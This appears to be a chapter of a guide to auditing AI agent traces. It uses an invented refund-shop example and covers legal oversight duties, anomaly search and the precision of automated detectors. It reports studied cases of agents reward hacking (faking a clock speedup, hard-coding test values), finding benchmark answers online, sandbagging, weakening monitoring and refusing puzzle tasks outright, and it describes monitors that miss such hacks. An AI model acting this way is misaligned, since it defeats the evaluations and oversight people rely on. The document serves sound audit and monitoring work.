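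The evaluation cost about $0.019 per trace and took about 139 seconds. At that price, checking the shop's 40,000 runs would cost about $760 a month, and the shop could process many at once. Reading the results would be harder, because even if AgentPex flagged only one run in ten, the two reviewers would have 4,000 flagged runs to read. Sharma and colleagues warn of alert fatigue and suggest ranking violations by severity and merging duplicates. Duplicates are likely, since the extractor may list one instruction as both an output rule and a transition rule, so that one mistake is penalised twice. The researchers judged each trace only once, so it is unclear how much the verdicts would change if they repeated the evaluation.

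### Duties that the prompt leaves out

AgentPex extracts only explicit rules, so an auditor can trace most of its findings back to a sentence in the prompt. But if the prompt omits a duty, AgentPex produces no rule for it, and no run will fail for neglecting it. In the banking dispute described earlier, the agent had to tell the customer where to send written confirmation. If the bank's prompt had not mentioned this, the agent would probably have left it out, and a check built from the prompt would not have detected the omission.

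An outdated prompt causes a similar problem. Suppose the shop cuts its refund period from 30 days to 14 but forgets to update the prompt. The agent tells customers they have 30 days, and a check that takes its rules from the prompt marks this as correct.

The shop should therefore list its obligations from the laws, contracts and current policies that apply to it, then check the prompt for each one. If a duty is missing, reviewers can report that before reading any traces. The omission also changes who is responsible, since an agent can't disobey an instruction that nobody gave it, though the customer is just as badly informed. The comparison also reveals instructions that no policy requires, such as a limit of one tool call at a time. Engineers may have good reasons for these, but violations of them can usually wait.

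### What the law asks of a reviewer

#### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies its detailed duties on logging and human oversight only to "high-risk" systems. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed those duties. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. They apply from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems built into products that EU safety law regulates. The original Act was to apply generally from 2 August 2026, with the last of its rules applying by 2 August 2027. In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European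 Union, the legislators attribute the unexpectedly heavy burden on companies partly to late technical standards.

The refund agent is probably not high-risk. If the shop also used an agent to screen job applicants, that agent would probably be high-risk, and the shop would have to prepare for four articles.

Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically over its lifetime. Under the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring after sale, and let the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) monitor its operation. For most systems, the article doesn't list the fields to store. A log could contain every model output and still lack the policy version or the reviewer's reasons. Whether that is enough would depend on how a regulator interprets "relevant" events.

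The consolidated text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, reject or reverse a decision, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. For the screening agent, this means a reviewer must be able to overturn a rejection, so an approval screen with no "reverse" option would not be enough.

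Article 14 doesn't define effective oversight in a way that an auditor could measure directly. It sets no minimum share of decisions to review, time per decision or rate of errors caught, and requires measures in proportion to the system's risk, autonomy and context. The clause on automation bias is about awareness, so a company could train its reviewers to recognise the bias without testing whether they still had it. The article is more exact about remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately verify an identification before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

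Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* cites Article 19 for the duty on the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26* gives the wording for deployers, who must keep their logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The article doesn't specify what period suits a screening agent, and six months may be too short if rejected applicants can still complain after that. Because the deployer's duty covers only logs under its control, it also leaves a gap when a supplier holds the traces.

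Article 26 also requires deployers to provide competent human oversight and monitor the system's operation, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Where EU financial law already regulates the internal governance of banks and other financial institutions, complying with those rules counts as meeting the AI Act's monitoring duty. A bank's auditor therefore has to consult financial law to learn what to monitor. Article 26 does not specify how many of an agent's decisions anyone must read.

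#### The GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation already applies, and it isn't limited to high-risk AI. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

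The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A refused $240 refund is a less obvious case. The word "solely" is difficult for the reviewer because Article 22 doesn't specify how much a person must do before a decision stops being solely automated. A company that relies on human review to keep its decisions outside the article therefore needs evidence that its reviewers actually considered the cases.

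#### California's law on dismissals

On 30 September 2026, California's governor signed SB 947, which applies from 1 July 2027. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), prohibits employers from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If an employer relies primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision. If that person can't corroborate it, or concludes that the system's output is "inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading", the employer may not use the output. The employer must also give the employee written notice that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output, and the employee may ask for a description of the data used.

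The law could apply to the audit itself. Suppose the shop is in California and its software scores supervisors by how many faulty refunds they approve. If the shop wants to dismiss supervisor S-04 mainly because of her score, the software probably counts as an automated decision system, and a reviewer has to corroborate the score first. The reviewer could read the refunds she approved, interview colleagues or consult her personnel file. But the statute also allows the reviewer to rely on the data that produced the score. If the software attributed another supervisor's approvals to S-04, a reviewer who looked only at that data could corroborate the wrong score.

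The statute doesn't define "primarily relies" or "corroborate", or set qualifications for the reviewer. National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* predicts litigation over "primarily relies". Once someone has shown that an employer used such a system in a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. That will be difficult without a record of the review. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, though courts can also award other remedies.

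### The evidence file for one finding

Whether the rule comes from a statute or from the shop, an outsider should be able to repeat the judgment from the file. Suppose the shop did cut its refund period to 14 days on 15 September, and three days later the agent told a customer that she had 30. With invented values, the file for this violation of rule B could contain:

| Item | Content |
|---|---|
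| Rule | Rule B, rubric version 3 |
| Policy | Refund policy 15, in force from 15 September: "14 days from delivery" |
| Why the rule applied | Agent described the refund period; customer ordered on 16 September, after the change |
| Trace passage | 18 September, step 6: "You have 30 days from delivery to request a refund"; hash of the record |
| Evidence to the contrary | None found: no exception from a supervisor, no later correction |
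| Judgment | Violated; agent overstated the period by 16 days |
| Automated check | Version 7 of the check; verdict "violated", visible to the reviewer only after her own decision |
| Reviewer | R-02, with authority to confirm violations |
| Date | Opened 2 October, 10:14; decided 10:21 |
| Follow-up | Sent for investigation; shop told customer the correct period on 2 October |

The order date is there because a customer who bought before the change might still be entitled to 30 days, in which case the agent's sentence would have been correct. Listing contrary evidence gives the reviewer a reason to look for it and helps others see what she overlooked. If she changes her mind, she should add a new dated judgment and leave the old one in place.

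The shop also needs files for runs that passed review, or it can't show that its reviewers examined anything except failures. For rule A, 40,000 separate files would be pointless. The shop can store the query, its version, the date it ran and the verdict for each run, and open a full file only for violations and undetermined cases.

### Proof of a review and proof that it worked

The file above proves that someone using R-02's account opened the trace, spent up to seven minutes on it and entered a judgment. The quoted passages make it likely that she read the relevant part. A supervisor's approval usually leaves a smaller record, perhaps only a name and a time.

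Companies often have less evidence of oversight than they suppose. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observes that teams tend to offer an organisational chart as evidence. It calls instead for a named reviewer, that person's authority, the events that trigger intervention, the escalation route, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that typical system logs are insufficient for high-risk work that people and AI share, because many serious failures arise from unclear roles or from how people exercise oversight. Richer records would show who could have stopped a decision and what that person did, but not whether the person would have noticed an error.

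Suppose supervisor S-04 received 500 refund requests in September and approved 498. Her approval rate would be the same whether she examined each request carefully and found almost nothing wrong or clicked "approve" without reading. The shop could find out more by adding 20 test requests with known faults, such as a photograph of a different product, and blocking any payment on them. Her approvals would be better evidence that requests are valid if she refused 18 of the tests than if she refused 3, which would suggest that her approvals show very little. The result would apply only to the kinds of fault tested, and it could overstate how well she checks real requests if she guessed which ones were fake.

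## Finding problems that nobody specified in advance

The checks for rules A and B find only violations of those two rules. Suppose the shop replaces prompt 31 with prompt 32 on 16 October, and on some claims from customers who write in Spanish, the agent starts asking again for a photograph of the damaged item that the customer has already sent. It sometimes asks five or six times, until the customer gives up. The shop has no rule against asking for the same photograph twice. Rule A doesn't apply because the agent pays nothing, and the agent complies with rule B because it describes the refund policy correctly.

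Auditors find these problems by exploring the traces, and what they find can be hard to imagine beforehand. When Transluce released Docent, its tool for analysing traces, one example it gave was a run in which GPT-4o failed a task repeatedly and then wrote nonsense about "chestnut facts".

### Counts and outliers

Exploration usually starts with counts, because a program can produce them for all 40,000 runs with very little computation. For each run, it can record the number of messages, the duration, the calls to each tool, the errors and the reason the run stopped. The auditors then look for runs that differ greatly from the rest.

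The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, did this for nine models that each attempted 71 security puzzles ten times. To solve a puzzle, an agent had to find and submit a hidden piece of text. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, published in October 2025, covers all 6,390 traces. Most contained 100 to 800 messages, but about 30% of the traces from one model, B4, were around 800 messages long. When the researchers opened these, they found that 95% of the model's messages were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually submitted the refusal as its answer, and it called the submission tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. AISI could not tell from these runs whether B4 could solve the puzzles.

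Counting tool calls exposed another fault. The software was designed for agents that include a tool call in every message, but three models did so in fewer than 75% of their messages. Whenever a model left out the call, the software inserted a message telling it to continue, which used up some of the text that the model could process. AISI suspects that this lowered performance and that different instructions might have helped, but it tested neither idea.

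Reviewers can use success rates to look for faults outside the agent. Kirgis and colleagues looked for airline tasks that agents solved less than 5% of the time and on which the more capable models failed relatively often. More capable models should do better than weaker ones on a task that is just difficult, so this pattern suggests the task itself is faulty.

Counts miss any problem that leaves the numbers unchanged. For example, an agent can misstate the refund period in as many messages as it would take to state it correctly. The photograph problem does change the numbers. The shop's software ends every conversation at 60 messages, and 44 runs reached that limit in the two weeks after the new prompt, up from 20 in the two weeks before. Each period had about 18,000 runs, so an auditor who looked only at the average length would have missed the increase.

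### Reading the odd runs

Someone has to read the unusual traces to find out why they are unusual. Runs that stopped at a limit and very short successes are good candidates. If the agent paid a refund after a single message, for example, it probably skipped the order lookup. AISI checked its puzzle runs for solutions in the model's first message, which would have meant a lucky guess or broken grading, and found none.

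Before counting anything, AISI's researchers read failed attempts at ten tasks and noted how each model went wrong. One switched back and forth between approaches. Several gave up, stopped using their tools and wrote long messages of resignation, one of which began "My dearest friend". The researchers then plotted message length and tool calls for ten tasks that no model had solved. In three models, long messages became more common as the task went on, and tool calls tended to be missing where those messages appeared. The plots covered only ten attempts per model, but they let the researchers check an impression that might have come from a few memorable traces.

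Odd runs are unrepresentative by definition, so reading them can't establish how common a problem is. AISI acknowledges that its reviewers had no fixed protocol for recording what they saw and no sampling procedure for bounding how often it occurred. Reviewers who read only failures also can't tell whether the same behaviour is just as common in successful runs, so the shop's reviewers should read some ordinary runs too.

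One reviewer reads 20 of the 44 long runs that followed the prompt change. In nine of them, the agent asks for a photograph that the customer has already sent, and all nine conversations are in Spanish. This is a promising lead, but nine conversations are still weak evidence.

### Searching the text

A text search covers every trace and works best when the wording hardly varies. AISI found the sentence "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" in 30% of B4's traces and 10% of those from another model, B5. It also found a warning about the provider's usage policy in 31% of B5's traces. Anyone can repeat the search, so few people would dispute the results.

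Searches miss text that uses other wordings, as Dubois and colleagues found with refusals, or other languages. If the shop's reviewer searched for "photo", they would find thousands of ordinary claims in English but miss Spanish conversations in which the agent wrote "foto" or "imagen".

A language model can search by meaning instead. AISI had GPT-4.1 read individual messages and mark any that meant the same as a given statement, such as that the task can't be solved with the information provided. On unsolved tasks, three models made statements of this kind in 20% to 60% of their messages. However, the method found almost nothing in B5, even though the text search had found refusals in a tenth of its traces. The GPT-4.1 search covered only 20 tasks and read only the model's commentary, which was blank in more than three quarters of B5's messages. Either limit could explain the difference.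 AISI recommends checking results by several methods.

The amount of text that the model reads at once also matters. AISI got more reliable labels from single messages than from whole traces. But labelling single messages would miss the photograph problem, because each request for a photograph is reasonable on its own. The model can detect the fault only if it can also see that the customer has already sent one.

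### Summaries and clusters

Clustering can help reviewers find problems they did not know to search for. A language model summarises each run, and then the same model or another sorts the summaries into groups and names them. This can bring together runs that share a problem but have no wording in common.

In an example from Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, a program selects 100 traces, a language model writes one or two sentences about any mistakes in each, and a larger model sorts these summaries into 5 to 10 categories. Each of these choices affects what the auditors see. The photograph problem occurs in about 40 of the shop's 18,000 runs after the prompt change, so a random sample of 100 would include none of them about 80% of the time.

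Even if the sample included one, the summariser might not treat a polite request as a mistake and might write only that the customer never completed the claim. If the agent also got a price wrong in the same run, a two-sentence summary might mention only the price. The second model receives only the summaries, so it can't recover what they omit. With a limit of ten categories, a single strange case will probably be lost in a large group with a name such as "poor communication".

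Clusters therefore reflect the summariser's choices as well as the agent's behaviour, and the size of a cluster is a poor estimate of how common a problem is. Auditors can repeat the process with a different question or number of categories to see which clusters still appear. They can also divide a large cluster into smaller ones, which Transluce calls recursive clustering. Under its sample instructions, the software continues until each failure is common in the data and specific enough for a developer to fix. That helps a developer decide what to fix next, but auditors also care about rare, serious errors, such as a refund paid to the wrong person, and should ask for those separately.

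Anthropic's Clio, published in 2024, is an earlier clustering system designed for conversations that analysts aren't supposed to read. A language model extracts general features of each conversation, such as its topic. The system then groups similar conversations, names the groups without including personal details, and arranges them in a hierarchy. Clio discards groups that contain too few people or conversations, which protects privacy but removes many of the rare cases that an auditor might want. More recent tools for agent traces, including Docent, let a reviewer open the runs in a cluster. With these tools, the shop would have to protect its customers by restricting access.

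### Docent and questions about a whole collection

Transluce describes Docent as a tool for summarising, clustering and searching agent transcripts. A team loads its traces into a collection, along with metadata such as the model, task and score. It then describes a behaviour in ordinary language, and a language model checks each run for it. The shop could search for "the agent asks for something the customer has already provided", and the search would work in any language the model understands.

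Docent can cluster the matching runs by cause. If a pattern seems worth tracking, the team can turn its description into a rubric, compare a language model's verdicts with human labels, and then have the model apply the rubric to the whole collection. These searches can also uncover faults in the agent's environment, such as the missing software packages mentioned earlier.

The Docent Agent, which works through a coding assistant such as Claude Code, lets a user ask a question about all the runs at once. If the user asks why a new model does worse than the old one, the agent can query the metadata for tasks where the score fell, have a language model compare failed and successful runs of the same task, and write a report that cites the runs behind each claim.

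According to Transluce's documentation, each step can cite only the material it received directly. If the last step received 100 summaries, its citations lead to those summaries, and a reviewer who wants to see the customer's own words has to trace them back through an earlier step. A citation also can't show that an example is typical.

#### Analysis plans

A coding assistant can make mistakes that nobody would notice from reading its report. Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) lists wrongly parsed data, unjustified assumptions and cherry-picked examples. The assistant's log may reveal these mistakes, but the important decisions are hard to find among hundreds of lines.

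An analysis plan sets out these decisions as separate steps. A query step uses a database query to select, group or count data, and gives the same result each time it runs on the same data. In a reading step, a language model reads what the query returned. Docent shows each query with a table of its results, and each reading step with its full prompt, so a person can check the method without reading the program.

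In its demonstration, Transluce looked for cheating on SWE-rebench, a benchmark of software engineering tasks. The query selected 200 runs marked as successful, and a language model scored each one for suspicious behaviour. Transluce reports finding cases of cheating in about 15 minutes. The visible query shows that failed runs were excluded, so any rate of cheating would apply only to successful runs. The plan also shows which metadata the language model received. By default it receives none, so if the shop stored the policy version only as metadata, the model could not use it to judge a statement about refunds.

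Small details of a query can skew which runs an analysis includes. The 100-trace example sorts traces by identifier and takes the first 100, which gives a fair sample only if the identifiers are random. If the shop numbered its runs in order, all 100 would come from the first two hours of the month. Docent's queries also return at most 10,000 rows at a time, so an analysis that relied on a single query could leave out 30,000 of the shop's runs.

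If the team has turned on manual approval, a person can check the plan before the language model starts reading. According to Transluce's *Analysis Quickstart*, with automatic approval the coding assistant carries out its plans without separate confirmation unless the user asks to review one. The plan remains available afterwards, but people who are satisfied with a report may never open it. The plan also can't show whether the language model judged each run correctly. Checking that requires comparing its judgments with human labels.

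### Shortcuts, leaked answers and faulty tasks

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest published use of Docent on agent benchmarks. The study ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 runs costing about $40,000, then applied Docent rubrics to 1,634 traces from three of the benchmarks. The rubrics covered violations of instructions, failed tool calls, recovery from errors, checking of results, obstacles in the environment, and shortcuts.

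In eight cases, an agent that was supposed to research a question found the benchmark's answers online. Other agents wrote plausible values directly into their programs to pass the tests. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent ran into an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file. The researchers also found agents taking actions that would do serious harm outside a test, such as booking a flight with the wrong credit card. Such a run could score zero on a benchmark, the same as a run in which the agent declined to answer.

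The finding that most affected the study was that the agent software distributed with τ-bench included actual benchmark tasks as examples in its prompt. This made the agent's scores worthless as a measure of skill. The team discovered the problem only after paying for the runs, and excluded them from its results.

To check Docent's accuracy, Kapoor and colleagues read a sample of the runs it had flagged, which let them estimate precision but not recall. NIST, the US standards agency, has the same difficulty in its work on cheating by agents. Its researchers manually confirmed every case they reported, but they warn that their tool may have missed others. All these counts are best treated as minimums.

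Kirgis and colleagues checked τ-bench's airline tasks more fully, using runs from 13 models. They first identified suspicious tasks by their success rates. They then gave two language models the policy, the trace and the reference answer for failed runs, and asked whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault. Finally, they checked all 50 tasks by hand. Of the 25 faulty tasks, nine had reference answers that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. In one of these, the tool for upgrading a passenger's cabin changed only the price.

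| Reviewer | Tasks flagged | Also faulty in the manual check | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 | 66% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 | 73% | 96% |
| Separate team at Amazon | 24 | 20 | 83% | 80% |

The language models found nearly all the faulty tasks but also flagged about ten sound ones each, so they were useful for choosing what to read but not for making the final judgment. The Amazon team had checked the tasks by hand, and its labels matched those of Kirgis and colleagues on 41 of the 50 (a kappa of about 0.64), so two groups of people who looked carefully at the same material still disagreed on nearly one task in five.

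Agents passed all five attempts on fewer than 2% of the faulty tasks, as calculated from the scores before and after the correction, so half of the benchmark had contributed almost nothing but failures. The corrected score of 40.0% may be slightly too high. The language models were instructed to review only failed runs, so they could not find tasks that were graded too leniently, and removing those tasks would have lowered the score.

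### From anecdotes to a systematic error

Kirgis and colleagues summarize their approach in four principles. Analysts should decide what the analysis is meant to establish and confirm that the traces contain the necessary evidence. They should validate their labels against human judgments on runs they did not use to write the rubric, then measure how the labels relate to outcomes.

How much evidence an auditor needs depends on the purpose of the audit. One confirmed case is enough to show that an agent has deleted a customer database, and the main danger is overlooking it. Showing that errors are concentrated in one group takes much more evidence, starting with a denominator, the number of runs in which the error could have occurred.

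A wrong denominator can make a normal result look suspicious. SWE-bench (2025), a benchmark in which agents repair real software, investigated a submission called Honeycomb because an unusually large share of its answers appeared to be exact matches. The submitted file contained 2,236 answers, but this version of the benchmark has only 500 tasks. Someone had probably uploaded the file for the full benchmark by mistake. Of the 500 relevant answers, 16 (3.2%) were exact matches, which was normal.

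Auditors also need a comparison group, since they can't judge whether a rate of 3% is high without knowing what is usual. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* analysed about 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and looked for cases where the agent weakened monitoring or review without permission. Language models found severe cases in 1.9% of 4,990 sessions from a public dataset and in 0.0% of 3,671 sessions from Transluce's own work. With groups this large, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the sessions came from different people and projects, so the cause can't be determined from this comparison.

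Transluce warns that a language model asked to compare two traces is likely to report a difference even when there isn't a valid one. It recommends having the model measure the behaviour in each trace separately, and then having a person compare the results. Asking the model for a direct comparison is still a good way to get ideas for what to measure.

Even a real association may not be causal. In the three benchmarks that Kapoor and colleagues analysed, agents that checked their results were between 13% and 87% more likely to succeed. Checking may well help, but some tasks are probably easier both to solve and to check, which would also produce an association. Kirgis and colleagues recommend statistical controls for differences between tasks and models, and advise against causal claims without an experiment or something close to one.

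### The photograph problem in numbers

The shop's auditors have nine Spanish conversations in which the agent asked again for a photograph. To find out whether these are part of a pattern, they count all claims for damaged goods in the two weeks before and after the prompt change. They call a claim abandoned if the conversation ended without a refund or a refusal. With invented numbers, the results are:

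| Language | Abandoned, 2–15 October | Abandoned, 16–29 October | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 240 of 6,000 (4.0%) | 246 of 6,000 (4.1%) | 1.0 |
| Spanish | 16 of 400 (4.0%) | 56 of 400 (14.0%) | 3.5 |
| Six other languages | 32 of 800 (4.0%) | 34 of 800 (4.3%) | 1.1 |
| All | 288 of 7,200 (4.0%) | 336 of 7,200 (4.7%) | 1.2 |

The risk ratio is the later rate divided by the earlier one. For all languages combined, the rate rose from 4.0% to 4.7%, which a manager could easily dismiss as ordinary variation. If the auditors had compared counts instead of rates, they might have concluded that the problem was in English, since English-speaking customers abandoned more than four times as many claims.

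The auditors could not have ruled out other causes from the Spanish claims alone. In mid-October, a courier might have started breaking more parcels, or the provider might have changed the model. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model without notice while keeping the same name. The claims in other languages serve as a comparison group. Their rates hardly changed, so a cause that affected all customers equally can't explain the Spanish figures, although a new model that was worse only in Spanish still could.

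The auditors also have to consider how many comparisons they made. They compared the two periods for 8 languages and 12 types of product, 20 groups in all. A difference is commonly called significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. Even if nothing had changed in any of the 20 groups, about one would be expected to show a significant difference. The result for garden tools seems to be an example of this. Customers abandoned 5 of 100 claims before the change and 14 of 100 after it, and chance would produce a difference that large about 3% of the time.

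A simple correction is to divide the 5% by the number of comparisons, which gives a limit of 0.25%. Garden tools no longer pass, but the Spanish result still passes easily because chance would produce it only about once in a million times. The correction is strict and can reject real problems, especially in small groups, so the auditors keep garden tools on a list to check again. They also have to count every comparison they tried, including those that showed nothing. That is harder when a coding assistant has made dozens of comparisons, though an analysis plan at least records the ones run as steps in the plan.

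The counts show that customers abandoned more claims, but not that photographs were the reason. A reviewer reads 30 of the 56 abandoned Spanish claims from after the change, mixed with all 16 from before it, with the dates and prompt versions hidden. She finds repeated requests for a photograph in 22 of the 30 later claims and in one of the 16 earlier ones. This fits the table, where the 56 later claims are about 40 more than the old rate would have produced.

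Finally, the auditors test the pattern on runs they did not use to find it. They had picked out Spanish because it was the most extreme of 20 groups, and the most extreme result in a set tends to overstate the real difference. In the following week, customers abandoned 26 of 200 Spanish claims (13%) and 123 of 3,000 English ones (4.1%). For garden tools, the rate returned to 4% (2 of 50).

The shop now has good evidence of a systematic error in Spanish conversations that began around when the prompt changed. It doesn't yet know whether prompt 32 caused the error. To find out, it would have to run both prompts on the same claims with the same model.

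## Building automated detectors and measuring their accuracy

Now that the shop's auditors know about the photograph problem, they can use a detector to search every run for it. They also need a detector for rule B. A detector is easy to write. Meridian Labs' *Workflow* explains that in Inspect Scout, it can be a single yes-or-no question that a language model answers about each trace. Most of the work is measuring how often the answers are right.

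### From a word search to a rubric

When their word search missed too many refusals, Dubois and colleagues replaced it with a rubric that has four classes:

| Class | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| No refusal | Makes an honest attempt at the task |
| Partial refusal | Refuses at some point but still makes real progress |
| Indirect refusal | Avoids the task without openly refusing |
| Critical refusal | Keeps refusing and never attempts the task |

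A language model applied the rubric to whole traces, because an agent may refuse at first and comply later. The team tried the detector on ten traces and then on ten more. In these trials, the model sometimes kept solving the puzzle in the trace instead of grading the trace, so the team rewrote the prompt to make the grading task clear.

They then compared the detector with human labels on 400 traces. It chose the right class for 99.0% of them. On the simpler question of whether the agent refused at all, it had an F1 score of 0.998. F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

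F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A detector with a precision of 67% and a recall of 80% has an F1 of 0.73. The score stays close to the lower of the two, so flagging everything doesn't produce a high F1. If 10% of runs contain the problem and the detector flags them all, its recall is 100% but its F1 is only 0.18. An F1 of 0.998 requires precision and recall to both be above 99%.

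The shop's own detectors probably won't do nearly as well. Refusals are easy to detect because agents usually announce them, whereas a wrong refund deadline reads just like a right one. Only one researcher labelled the validation traces, on the grounds that refusal is fairly objective, so nobody knows how often a second person would have disagreed. The paper names GPT-5 as the model under validation but reports scores for Sonnet 4, so it's unclear which model the scores are for. It also describes the 400 traces as 25% of the dataset, although they are 32% of the 1,247 traces it counts earlier.

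The team later widened the indirect class to cover agents that give up, but it checked the new rubric against the same 400 traces, so that result may be too favourable.

### Choices in the design

Dubois and colleagues also collect advice on designing detectors, and acknowledge that much of it comes from informal experience.

A detector can read a whole trace at once or in chunks. Language models tend to overlook details in the middle of a long text. Chunks reduce this risk but can separate messages that the detector has to compare. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, split traces into chunks and repeated the first five messages in each one for context. This would work for rule B if those messages included the refund policy, but not for the photograph problem if the customer sent her picture later.

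The verdict can be binary, which is easy to count, or graded, which lets reviewers deal with serious cases first. For rule B, the shop could separate misstatements that might cost a customer money from harmless ones, such as telling a customer who is well within the refund period that it is one day shorter than it really is. Each grade needs its own definition, because models use undefined number scales badly. When METR asked for scores from 0 to 10, most models rarely used the values in between, so moving the threshold from 4 to 7 would probably have changed few verdicts.

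Asking the detector for its explanation before its verdict helps because the explanation can then influence the verdict. A language model produces text in order, so an explanation that comes afterwards can only justify the verdict already given. The benefit is smaller for models that already reason before they answer. The detector should also cite the messages it relied on, which makes it less likely to report content that isn't in the trace.

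A graded rubric can include an "other" class, with a required explanation, for runs that fit none of the definitions. In the shop, this class might reveal an agent that quotes a competitor's refund policy, a case the rubric's author didn't anticipate.

The rubric should include anything that affects what counts as a violation, along with examples of runs that do and don't qualify. Suppose an engineer notices that the detector flags jokes about refunds and adds "ignore jokes" to its prompt but not to the rubric. The two reviewers, who label from the rubric, would then apply a different rule from the detector, so comparing their labels with its output would no longer measure the detector's mistakes.

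#### Why a new model needs a new validation

A choice that improves one model can make another worse. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) measured this for detectors of reward hacking, which means exploiting a test to score well without doing the intended task. It used AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen run with reward hacking a higher score than a randomly chosen run without it. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

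Removing the agent's written reasoning from the trace raised the AUROC of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, from 0.779 to 0.849, but lowered that of Qwen Flash, a stronger model from the same family, from 0.977 to 0.950. In another test, a model first picked out suspicious excerpts, and the detector judged only those. Qwen Flash reached 0.958 with its own excerpts but only 0.879 with excerpts chosen by the weaker GPT-5 Nano.

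The shop therefore has to revalidate the whole detector whenever it changes the model, the prompt or the part of the trace that the model reads. This takes little work once human labels exist. Inspect Scout stores them in a file that pairs each trace with its expected answer, and can check a detector against that file on every scan.

### Why 976 flags contain only 180 violations

Suppose the shop's detector for rule B does well in validation. It has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%, meaning that it flags 2% of the runs that contain no misstatement. The agent misstates the policy in 200 of the month's 40,000 runs, which leads to these results:

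| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstatement | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| No misstatement | 796 | 39,004 | 39,800 |
| Total | 976 | 39,024 | 40,000 |

Only 180 of the 976 flags are right, so the precision is 18%. The detector rarely makes a mistake on any one run, but it has 39,800 chances to raise a false alarm and only 200 chances to find a violation. The same calculation works for any detector:

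precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Other measures can hide the problem. Inspect Scout's summary of a scan reports balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of sound runs that the detector leaves unflagged. For this detector, it is the average of 90% and 98%, or 94%. Meridian Labs recommends balanced accuracy because it works better than plain accuracy when one kind of trace is much more common. Scout also reports precision, but in a different view, and a manager who saw only the 94% would not expect so many of the flags to be false.

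Even the reported precision can mislead, because a validation set usually contains far more violations than ordinary traffic so that there are enough to measure recall. On a set with 100 violations and 100 sound runs, the same detector would raise 90 true flags and 2 false ones, for a precision of 98%. To estimate precision on ordinary traffic, the shop should put the recall and false-positive rate from the validation set into the formula with its best estimate of the real base rate.

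That calculation needs an accurate false-positive rate, which is hard to get from a small set. If the detector flags 4 of 200 sound runs, the measured rate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 5%. Over a month, that range corresponds to roughly 200 to 2,000 false flags.

Raising recall to 100% would increase precision only from 18% to 20%, whereas halving the false-positive rate would increase it to 31%. A second, more careful detector can help more, and it has to read only the 976 flagged runs. If it kept 95% of the true flags and removed 90% of the false ones, the reviewers would receive about 251 flags, of which 171 would be correct. The shop would have to measure those two rates on flagged runs, though, because the second detector may well misclassify the same runs as the first.

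### Tests on agent traces

The published results for language-model detectors on agent traces are no better than the invented figures for rule B. METR had been using detectors in its evaluations without a reliable way to check them, so it built a dataset called MALT. The dataset contains 10,919 traces from 21 models working on software and research tasks, and people reviewed 2,690 of them. It covers reward hacking and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming).

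The best detector, which used GPT-5, had an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. METR estimated that its staff could handle a false-positive rate of about 5% during an evaluation. At that rate, its best detectors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. A 5% rate is manageable for an evaluation team with a few hundred traces, but it would produce too many false flags for the shop to handle with 40,000. At that rate, a detector for rule B with 87% recall would give the shop 174 true flags and 1,990 false ones, a precision of 8%.

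Some of the missed cases were obvious. In one run, an agent asked to speed up a program changed the clock instead, so the program appeared to run a thousand times faster. A comment in its code described this as a performance trick. The detector, which used o4-mini, gave the run a suspicion score of 0 and wrote that the agent had not tampered with any timers. A simple search for code that changes the clock would have found the line, which is a good reason to run one alongside a language model.

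Hiding the agent's written reasoning made sandbagging harder to detect but seemed to make little difference for reward hacking, though that comparison had few runs. Sandbagging may leave nothing unusual in the output, whereas reward hacking normally shows in the code. Violations of Rule B also appear in the output, because the misstatement is always in a message to the customer.

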